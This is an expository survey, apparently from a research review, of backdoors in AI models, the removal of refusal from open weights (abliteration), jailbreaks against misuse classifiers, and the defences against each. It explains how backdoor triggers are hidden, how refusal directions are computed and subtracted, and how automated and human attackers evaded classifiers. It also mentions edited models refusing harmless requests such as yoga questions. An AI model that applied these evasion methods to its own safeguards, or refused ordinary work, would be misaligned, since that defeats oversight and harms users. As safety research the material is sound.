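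Dishonest hosts whose copies have different fingerprints can also collude by comparing the copies' answers and avoiding any on which the copies disagree. Giving each fingerprint to a random selection of copies counters this, because some fingerprints are then common to all the colluding hosts. In a simulation with 2,048 copies and three colluding hosts, about 500 fingerprints per copy were enough to identify one of the hosts almost every time. The number that guarantees this grows in proportion to 2ᴷ × Kᴷ⁺¹ for K hosts, rising about 20-fold from two hosts to three and another 25-fold from three to four. Larger groups also have to run more copies for every question, which limits how many hosts would find collusion worthwhile.

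Thousands of fingerprints protect the owner against leaks, collusion and false accusations, but not against a host who suppresses whatever the model has memorised, because all the fingerprints can then fail for the same reason. The attack on overconfident answers also defeated this scheme in a test with 16 fingerprints. If it suppressed 99% of 24,576 fingerprints, about 246 would survive. That would prove nothing, because the unmarked model already gives the planted answers about 1.4% of the time on average.

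Password locks have a similar weakness. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) examined models that showed an ability only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning such a model on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the ability without the password, even when the demonstrations covered only part of the subject. Rewarding good answers also worked in many cases, but less reliably. The length of the password made no difference because neither method involved guessing it. The lock can therefore hold only if outsiders cannot fine-tune the model, and the same is probably true of safety triggers.

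### A backdoor that works like a password

All the triggers described so far left something for a searcher to find or suppress. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a trigger doesn't have to. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved without the bank noticing.

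The company uses a digital signature, a number that is easy to check but that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message. It adds a signature check alongside the classifier. The check treats most of the application as the message, and some unimportant digits, such as the last ones of the loan amount, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's decision. If it isn't, the classifier works as normal. (The input needs room for a signature, which is easier to find in a photograph than on a loan form.)

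The trigger still either works or fails, and the bank can make as many queries as it likes. But a signature with one wrong digit fails just as a random number does, so the bank can't follow a decision boundary or test one digit at a time. If a random guess has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of being valid, the bank would need about as many queries as it takes to guess a 128-bit key. Seeing some approved applications doesn't help, because each signature is valid only for its own message, whereas anyone who has seen an ordinary trigger phrase once can use it.

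The proof needs several assumptions:

- One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography assumes this too.
- The auditor has realistic computing power.
- The auditor can only query the model. Someone who inspected the weights might notice the signature check, because this construction doesn't hide it, though they still couldn't produce an input that sets it off.
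- The saboteur builds the check into the network directly.

Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a backdoor that stays hidden from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. The saboteur tampers only with the random numbers that start the training. Distinguishing these numbers from untampered ones would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. But the proof covers only simple networks with one hidden layer. The saboteur also activates the backdoor by adding the same secret pattern to every input, so a single triggered example reveals it.

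In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that that network has a further weakness, because someone without the key can change its answers more effectively than the keyholder can. Their own construction covers deep networks and hides the backdoor even from an auditor with unlimited computing power, apart from a small statistical difference. It requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix, and the key gives its holder only pairs of very different inputs that produce almost the same output. An honest developer could use the same key to prove that they trained a model, with a check that takes two queries.

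A practical, undetectable backdoor is further off for language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) hides the backdoor's signature check with obfuscation, a technique for scrambling a program so that its code reveals nothing useful. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes this technique as still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a design that compiles cryptographic functions into a language model's weights. No efficient search can find an input that triggers the resulting backdoor, but an auditor who inspects the weights might notice it.

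A saboteur who can only slip examples into the training data can't get this protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this. If training on labelled examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the trigger rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor never works.

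Experiments on four language models of seven to nine billion parameters were consistent with this. Both the model and the defender learned the trigger when it depended on one secret position in the input, but neither did better than chance when it depended on a hard cryptographic problem.

However, the defender needs as many examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor as the saboteur used. Kaneko's theorem means that once enough of these inputs have come to light, for instance after an incident, the saboteur can't rely on cryptography to keep the rest of the rule secret. A defender who has never seen the backdoor triggered has no examples, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a scan like that of Bullwinkel and colleagues will succeed.

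### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can also try to clean a model without knowing whether it has a backdoor. Ordinary safety training has a poor record at this. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Anthropic researchers in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, and one made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports better results from a specialised method that disturbs the model's internal activations during training, at least in the models tested. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes planting a harmless backdoor and using what it shares with unknown backdoors to remove them.

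More training may have no effect on a secret trigger if a saboteur designed the model's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that anyone can rewrite a network as a slightly deeper one that gives the same outputs but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method.

One proposed defense is to add random noise to several copies of an input and average the model's answers. The noise should spoil the signature that triggers the backdoor. This works only if the noise is larger than the change the saboteur makes to the input. A saboteur who expects the noise can protect the signature with an error-correcting code, and the defender may then need so much noise that the classifier becomes useless.

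Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a way around this for some tasks. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) and is right for 85% of sums, but a saboteur may have rigged the sum 17 + 25. The defender picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 17 + 60, which gives 77, and 25 − 60, which gives 65. The defender then asks for 77 + 65 and gets 42, the correct answer, without asking for 17 + 25.

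If the program's errors are random, all three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). The defender repeats the calculation with new random numbers and takes the most common result, so the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of repetitions. The saboteur can't stop this by rigging more sums near 17 + 25, because the queries are spread over all possible sums. Rigging enough of those to matter would make the program visibly inaccurate. Noise averaging lacks this protection because it queries only inputs close to the original, and a saboteur can corrupt all of those with little effect on overall accuracy.

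Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for models that predict a quantity, if the true answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs. Their results also cover some yes-or-no tasks, including those that a shallow decision tree can describe. The defender needs no access to the weights and assumes nothing about how the saboteur built the backdoor. The only assumptions are about the task, which must have enough mathematical structure that the answers at random inputs determine the answer at the input being checked. Addition has that structure, but nobody has shown that writing an essay or a computer program does.

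## Why can refusal be removed from a model whose weights are public?

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can study and edit them in private, and so change how the model behaves, including whether it refuses. A company that runs its own model can also screen requests with a separate misuse classifier, but an attacker who runs a downloaded copy can leave the classifier out, leaving only the weights to produce refusals.

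### The refusal direction

When a language model processes a request, each layer produces activations, a list of several thousand numbers for each token. Each list is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for refusal in that space by averaging a model's activations over harmful requests, which it normally refuses, and separately over harmless requests, which it normally answers. The difference between the two averages is an arrow called the refusal direction.

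To stop the model refusing, they took away the part of each activation that lies along this arrow. If x is the activation and r is the refusal direction scaled to length one, the new activation is

x′ = x − (x · r) r,

where x · r is a single number that measures how far x extends along r.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (5, 3) for harmful requests and (1, 0) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so r is (0.8, 0.6). The harmful average extends 5.8 along r and the harmless average extends 0.8. Subtracting 5.8 × r from the first and 0.8 × r from the second leaves (0.36, −0.48) in both cases. The results always match because the averages differ only along r. Later layers can no longer use that difference to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

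Arditi and colleagues tested this on 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Because the subtraction is the same for every input, an attacker can make it permanent by editing the weights once.

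An attacker can find the refusal direction, which has thousands of components, by averaging over many harmful requests instead of guessing. Averaging cancels out most of the differences between the requests and leaves what they share, just as averaging many pictures with the same watermark would expose the watermark. This kind of edit is usually called abliteration, and according to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), it takes a few hundred example requests and one graphics processor. People have already published many edited models for download.

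In a test of 159 harmful requests on Llama-2 7B, the edit succeeded on only 22.6% when the model also received its developer's standard safety instructions. It succeeded on 79.9% without those instructions, which an attacker who runs the model can leave out.

### What else the edit changes

Refusal would be harder to remove if the same direction also carried abilities that the attacker wants to keep. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, looked for such a link in OLMo-3, whose developer publishes versions from different stages of training. By the end of pretraining, when the model had only learned to predict text, its directions for moral content had settled, but refusal had hardly begun to form. The difference between harmful and harmless requests in the pretrained model had a cosine of only 0.155 with the final refusal direction, where 1 means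 the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Later training added most of the refusal mechanism separately.

Reblitz-Richardson then removed one direction from each of three models and tested their moral judgment on 48 scenarios.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Moral judgments correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5%, 0% | 75%, 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100%, 0% | 87.5%, 81% |
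| Llama-3.1-8B | 90%, 47.5% | 75%, 60% |

In Llama, the edit removed only about half of the refusals and damaged the model's moral judgment. Random edits of the same size left that judgment almost unchanged. Reblitz-Richardson found that refusal in Llama draws on broad moral content, while in OLMo it depends mostly on a narrow signal that a request is harmful. Connecting refusal to more of what a model has learned might therefore make it harder to remove without damaging the model. However, these models differ in many other ways, and nobody has trained a model to test this.

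Removing refusal also adds little ability. Young cites a test in which a similar edit raised compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47%, while the model's score on security tasks rose only from 46% to 50%.

### Repeated openings

One proposed reason for the concentration is that the refusals used in training resemble one another. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, points out that many begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". On each example, training pushes the model's final activations towards the vector that represents the correct first token. If every refusal starts with "I", all the examples push in nearly the same direction, whether the request is about weapons or fraud.

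Stable rank measures how concentrated these pushes are. Suppose a matrix has one row for each example. Its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … measure how strongly the rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions, starting with the strongest. Then

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

The stable rank is 1 if all the rows lie along a single direction, and 4 if they extend equally along four. Removing the strongest direction leaves a fraction 1 − 1/(stable rank) of the total squared size, which is 0% in the first case and 75% in the second.

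Labunets proves a simple formula for the openings themselves. Give each refusal a row with a 1 in the column for its first token and a 0 everywhere else. The stable rank of this matrix is

1 / (largest share of any first token).

If every refusal opens the same way, the stable rank is 1. With four equally common openings, the largest share is 25% and the stable rank is 4. If 70% of refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 1.43, however varied the other 30% are. Adding some unusual refusals to the training data therefore barely raises the stable rank while one opening still dominates.

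The formula is exact for the openings but not for the activations, which also depend on what the model already predicts and on how the signal passes through its layers. Labunets measured the activations in OLMo-2 1B, a model with about one billion parameters, and found stable ranks of about 1 to 3.

In an August 2026 experiment, Labunets trained copies of this model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions. Depending on the copy, the refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens. Training stopped once a copy refused at least 60% of the questions, so that all copies started from a similar refusal rate. The copies with more varied openings generally had higher stable ranks, and removing their refusal direction reduced refusals by less.

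A second experiment used the original model and sets of 80 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal from a dataset. The sets were chosen to vary how many different openings those refusals had. The trend was similar, but this is weaker evidence because the requests changed along with the openings. The model's own refusals also began in far fewer ways than those in the dataset.

Both experiments used one small model and English text, and Labunets removed only one direction at a time. An attacker who expects varied openings could remove several, though this might weaken the model's other abilities. Labunets doubts that varied refusals would be a complete defence.

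### One dimension or several?

Other researchers have found more than one refusal direction in the same model. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent instead of averaging to search for directions that cause refusals when added and prevent them when removed, with little effect on harmless requests. They found cones of up to five dimensions, in which any positively weighted mixture of the basis directions controls refusal. They also found separate directions that control refusal but hardly affect one another.

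These extra directions don't necessarily protect the model, because each direction in such a cone can control refusal by itself and an attacker needs to find only one. They would help if the model kept refusing until the attacker had removed all of them.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, incomplete requests and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions were clearly different. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same proportion. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for instance by citing a policy or asking for missing details. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly reports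 that one direction led models to cite lack of knowledge as the reason for refusing and another led them to cite safety.

When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety refusals almost disappeared, but the models still refused about 30 to 50% of the requests in categories such as incomplete questions.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, counted how many steering directions they needed before adding more gave no further control over refusal. For safety refusals in two models, one direction was enough, and several different directions worked about equally well. When the models had been instructed to refuse everything, even five directions did not give reliable control.

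These findings are compatible because an attacker may have to remove only one direction, even if refusal as a whole has several dimensions and several directions can control safety refusals. In OLMo-3, where removing one direction is enough, Reblitz-Richardson found that 67 attention heads accounted for 80% of the attention heads' contribution to that direction. Spreading refusal over many components gives little protection if they all contribute to the same direction.

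GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it answers, is an exception. Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction that removed its refusals. A direction computed at the end of the request reversed 4% of refusals, and one computed at the end of the reasoning reversed none. A direction averaged over the whole reasoning stopped 88% of them, but only by making the output incoherent.

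Other methods can still change this model's refusals. When Reblitz-Richardson supplied reasoning that argued for answering, 6 of 10 refusals became answers. Young also notes that the developer of an editing method that doesn't rely on directions reports better results with it on GPT-OSS-20B.

### Spreading or disguising the signal

One defence trains models on extended refusals, which spread the signal over more of the response. In results Young cites, removing the refusal direction then reduced refusals by at most 10%, compared with 70 to 80% in unprotected models. Another defence removes the direction at random during training, so the model learns to refuse without it. Young cites a result in which this reduced attack success by about 95%. A related method, refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT), cut attack success from 53% to 10% on Llama-3-8B.

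ReFAT did much worse when other researchers tested it. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, used it to train other models with its published settings. On Qwen2.5-7B, removing one direction produced a harm score of 0.73 with ReFAT and 0.80 without it, where 1 is the most harmful. An attack that removes several directions made the ReFAT model more harmful than the undefended one.

INSEP, their own defence, tries to hide the difference that the attacker measures. Its training lowers the separability of harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction, which is

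(difference between the averages)² / (sum of the variances).

Suppose harmful requests average 10 along the direction and harmless ones average 2, each with a variance of 4. The separability is (10 − 2)²/(4 + 4) = 8. If training moves the averages to 6 and 5 without changing the variances, the separability drops to 1/8. Other parts of the training keep the model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so the model has to distinguish them in some other way.

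For example, harmless requests might all have values near 0, while half of the harmful ones have values near 5 and the other half near −5. Both groups then average about 0, so an attacker who subtracts one average from the other gets a difference of about 0, but a model could still recognise harmful requests by their distance from zero. INSEP may produce a different arrangement.

Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP and six earlier defences on models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the Qwen2.5-7B results show why they measured response quality as well as harm.

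| Defence | Harm after removing one direction | Harm after removing several | Harm after an automated search for the best edit | Coherent responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 99% |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 99% |
| ART, which also trains refusal to survive removal | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 98% |
| AMRA, which disguises refusal with random substitutes | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 54% |
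| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 100% |

AMRA had the lowest harm scores of these defences, but nearly half of its responses were incoherent. INSEP kept the model usable. Averaged over eight models, its combined score for safety and quality was 0.80, compared with 0.47 for the undefended models and 0.56 for the best earlier defence.

Brugere and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning, although further training was often enough to unlock password-locked models. They also didn't test attackers who search for a new direction on the defended model, non-linear edits, or attacks that compare the spread of the activations as well as their averages. In the example with values near 5 and −5, comparing the spread would reveal the difference immediately.

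Most of the attacks also estimated the direction from requests that overlapped with INSEP's training data, though the defence held in a separate test with unfamiliar requests.

Young also cites a test of defences designed to withstand fine-tuning. The attacker tried 96 versions of a direction-removing edit and kept the best one, which succeeded on 79 to 98% of harmful requests, compared with 99% on the undefended model.

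### Are newer models harder to edit?

In November 2026, Young compared five pairs of models, each made up of an older and a newer model. Young edited them with several direction-based methods and one optimisation-based method, which adjusts the weights until harmful requests produce internal outputs like those of harmless requests. An automatic judge then counted refusals of 972 harmful prompts that were not used in the editing.

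The first three columns of numbers give the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points. The last column gives the lowest refusal rate that any method achieved.

| Older and newer model | Before editing | After direction-based removal (average) | After optimisation-based removal | Lowest rate, older and newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13 | +11 | +34 | 4%, 14% |
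| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1 | +5 | −26 | 27%, 1% |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +1 | +37 | −3 | 4%, 11% |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +18 | −1 | −1 | 4%, 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16 | +17 | +14 | 5%, 18% |

After direction-based removal, newer models refused between 1 point less and 37 points more than their older counterparts. After optimisation-based removal, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more. Some of the newer models that refused more had also done so before editing. In the larger Qwen pair, for example, the newer model refused 13 points more before editing and 11 points more after direction-based removal.

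The differences are also uncertain because Young ran each method only once on each of the larger models. Repeated runs on the small Qwen pair suggest that the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 13 points from chance alone. Young accounted for this variation in two ways, and among the four larger pairs, only the direction-based increase for OLMo stood out under both.

Gemma's small increase in the refusal it kept after direction-based removal came entirely from 200 malicious-code requests that Young had compiled. The newer model kept 49 points more refusal than the older one on those requests, but 7 points less on the 772 public prompts. Nobody checked the automatic judge against human ratings of the edited models' answers.

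Even the newer OLMo model resisted only the methods that remove directions, which left it refusing 42 to 68% of the prompts. The optimisation-based method left it refusing 11%. An attacker can try every method and keep the best result. The five newer models refused 74 to 90% of the prompts before editing, and 1 to 18% after the most effective edit for each.

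## How much work does it take to get past a classifier that only says flagged or not flagged?

Editing the weights works only on models that people can download. When a company runs the model itself and screens the traffic with a separate misuse classifier, an attacker can change only the wording of the request. Most of the evidence on how hard it is to get past such a classifier this way comes from Anthropic, which pays people to attack its classifiers and publishes the results.

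### A classifier outside the model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's original design, which uses two language models fine-tuned as classifiers. The first reads the user's request. The second reads the answer as the main model writes it and, after each token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service cuts the answer off.

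The training data come from a list of plain-language rules (the "constitution") about what is allowed. The rules allow explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model writes sample requests and answers for each rule, and the developers add translations, paraphrases and known styles of jailbreak. To cover a new kind of misuse, they change the rules and retrain the classifier.

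A service that stops an answer partway through when it is flagged reveals slightly more than one bit, because the user sees where the answer stopped. If the service could stop at any of 1,000 tokens, or not at all, each result could reveal up to log₂ 1,001 bits, or about 10. The real figure is lower because some stopping points are much more likely than others.

### Why one attack that works on everything matters

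Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks, ways of prompting that reliably get past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field and produce detailed answers. Someone without scientific training who wanted to make a weapon would need correct answers to many questions and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

Suppose a process has ten steps, and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak that works 95% of the time, that chance rises to about 60%. The attacker also has to find the universal jailbreak only once, instead of searching again for every question.

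This example makes the defense look stronger than it is, because a real attacker can retry a failed step. Stopping universal jailbreaks also does little against an expert who needs only one missing fact.

### Thousands of hours of human attacks

In the first test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would make a protected model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 active participants spent about 4,700 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400 hours. None of the participants' 113 reports showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. The most successful participant got answers about as detailed as the unprotected model's to six of the questions, counting all attempts together.

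However, this prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, which made it impractical to deploy. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. It blocked more than 95% of a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks, while the model without classifiers blocked 14%.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system protected against questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's results page, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

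A 95% success rate against a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier will hold up against people who can adapt. More recently, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier blocks the jailbreak technique that prompted US export controls "in over 99% of cases". The fix is useful, but the same caution applies because the figure measures resistance to one known technique.

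In both human tests, participants received more feedback than a real attacker would. In the first, most could submit their answers, learn which ones were detailed enough, and try once more. In the public test, participants could use an automatic grader to check this whenever they wanted. Anthropic points out that a real attacker could check an answer only by following its instructions, which is slow and difficult.

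An attacker can see whether the classifier let an answer through, but also needs to know whether the answer is right. Someone removing a watermark from an essay can usually judge that, but a beginner asking about chemistry can't. The hours in these tests therefore probably understate the work for a beginner. They may overstate it for a determined expert, because participants earned money once they reached half the detail and had less reason to go further.

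### Reading the question and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past the original pair of classifiers. Some disguised the request so that the first classifier didn't recognise it. Others had the model give answers that looked harmless without the request, which the second classifier didn't see. Attackers could therefore work on each classifier's weakness separately.

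The researchers replaced the two separate checks with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it answered more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the separate checks and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, so the rate per query fell by about half.

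With only 15 vulnerabilities, this difference could be due to chance. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries, so if the two systems were equally easy to break, we would expect it to have about 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities. It would have two or fewer about 25% of the time (one-sided binomial test).

The discovery times are even weaker evidence. Four of the 13 attacks on the separate checks were universal, and the attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours finding them. The one universal attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. A single case can't establish an average, and both figures are self-reported.

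Cunningham and colleagues then built two systems that also read the whole exchange but use less computation. The table shows computation relative to the separate checks, which count as 100.

| System | Red-team queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
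| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were as easy to break as the separate checks, a gap this large would arise by chance 4 to 5% of the time. This is better evidence that reading the whole exchange helps, but it is still not strong. The test treats every discovery as independent, although one person may have found several. The newer systems also differ in other ways. For the last two, Anthropic changed half the questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave attackers sample questions with the marking scheme.

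The final system first screens every exchange with a probe, which adds almost no computation because it uses activations the main model has already computed. About 5.5% of traffic also goes to a second classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours, but no universal jailbreak. If every hour of attack were equally likely to produce a universal jailbreak, finding none in 1,736 hours would rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate higher than about one per 580 hours.

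In a month-long trial on real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Some of those queries were presumably harmful, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the share it flagged wrongly.

Bounty hunters are not the strongest attackers. None of them found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

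### An automated attack

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack had got past two deployed classifiers using only their yes-or-no answers. The attack took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's classifier, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's.

These prices leave out most of the work. UK AISI spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The institute's accounts were also exempt from bans, whereas repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account closed. The institute withheld the code and some of the details. The low running cost would matter most if somebody released a working tool, because later attackers could then skip the months of development.

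The query counts are similar to those in the human tests. Bounty hunters made 695,000 queries against the separate checks and found four universal attacks. The cost of each query changed most, since a script can send thousands for a dollar while a person has to think about what to try next.

### More context going in, more detail coming out

The exchange classifier receives more information than the separate checks did, but the user still learns only whether it flagged the exchange. Extra context like this can improve the decision without giving the attacker more feedback. A more detailed result, however, helps attackers who can see it, as numerical scores did in Kaneko and Baldwin's tests.

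An operator can collect a detailed result and keep it private. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic asks Claude to assess each conversation right after it responds. Claude records whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, whether it refused, how urgently a person should review the case, and a one-sentence reason.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, this method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged and 94% of the high-priority ones. The stronger classifier can be wrong too, so these figures measure agreement with it more than actual misuse. A 1% rate would be high for a system that blocks users, but reviewers can start with the most urgent cases. The assessment comes after the response, so it can't stop the first harmful answer, but it can help the operator find a campaign of misuse.

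Returning probabilities doesn't determine how robust a classifier is, either. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small comparison in which an adaptive search got 5 of 50 requests past a judge that returns probabilities and 11 of 50 past a language model doing the same job. The difference could be due to chance.

### Do graded replies raise the attacker's costs?

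A model can also give more than two kinds of reply. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to either comply or refuse, gave detailed figures when asked a technical question about igniting fireworks material, but refused a blunter question that asked for the same information. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) uses this example to argue that training should judge the content of the answer instead of the apparent intent of the request.

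Their method, safe completion, allows a full answer, a general answer without usable details, or a refusal that suggests alternatives. During training, each reply earns a reward

r = h × s,

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a dangerous answer has h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a useful general answer has h = 0.6 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to prefer the general answer.

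OpenAI used this method in GPT-5. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, GPT-5 gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe replies were also less harmful. On prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of them posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides safety training, but a controlled experiment on these biology prompts varied only the safety training. In that experiment, the new method matched refusal training on safety and scored about half a point higher on a four-point scale of helpfulness.

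Yuan and colleagues didn't measure how many attempts an attacker needs, and partial answers could help or hinder an attacker. They might show which wording brings out more detail, much as a score does. But getting past the boundary may be less useful if the model still withholds the dangerous specifics, and a beginner may not notice what is missing.

Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give some indirect evidence in *OpenSafeIntent*. They tested 20 models on ambiguous requests, each in five wordings with the same meaning. On average, all five replies were safe for 53% of the requests and all five were unsafe for 21%. For the remaining 25%, the result depended on the wording. So for nearly half of the requests, at least one of five ordinary paraphrases got an unsafe reply.

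The automatic grader rated 58% of general answers unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers, because an overview can still reveal a useful mechanism or weak point. When the model turned the request into a safer task and answered that instead, the share rated unsafe fell to 19%. On ambiguous requests, though, the grader's harm ratings differed from people's by an average of 0.78 points on a scale of 0 to 3.

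Most of these models weren't trained with OpenAI's method, and nobody was adapting the prompts to defeat them. The case for safe completions therefore rests on more useful replies and milder failures. To find out whether safe completions also make attacks harder, researchers would have to give the same attackers the same budget against two versions of one model and count the queries each version withstands.

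### How much capability does the attacker lose?

Heavily disguising a request may keep the model from answering it well, which would make the attack less useful. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under another.

Jailbreaks reduce a model's accuracy less as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless science questions. It measured losses as a share of each model's normal accuracy, so a fall from 60% to 40% is a 33% loss. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% on average. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at maximum length.

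Performance fell more on questions that required reasoning than on questions about facts. Across all models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a set that mostly tests recall of biology.

Many of the 28 jailbreaks no longer work, so the results for those that still get past a current classifier matter more than averages over all of them. Some heavy disguises evaded it on 52 to 92% of 25 harmful biology prompts, but reduced the model's capability by about a third. UK AISI's automated attack evaded it on 92 to 100% of the prompts, and reduced capability by less than 5% on all three protected models and by about 2% on Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning. Prompts that evaded the classifier more thoroughly didn't reduce capability further. The test scored one exchange at a time, so it doesn't cover defences that monitor an account over many queries.

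Zhu and colleagues studied only Claude models and assumed that performance losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Longer tasks may also be harder to do under a jailbreak. In a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 as an agent, a smaller set of jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to assume such losses when arguing that a model is safe to release, unless they have measured the losses for that model, jailbreak and task.

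## When does a tripwire work against someone who knows about it?

UK AISI's automated attack could make hundreds of thousands of queries because the institute's accounts were exempt from bans. Like a misuse classifier, a tripwire gives a one-bit result, but the defender acts the first time it fires, for instance by ending the session or closing the account. This is practical only if the tripwire almost never fires on innocent people.

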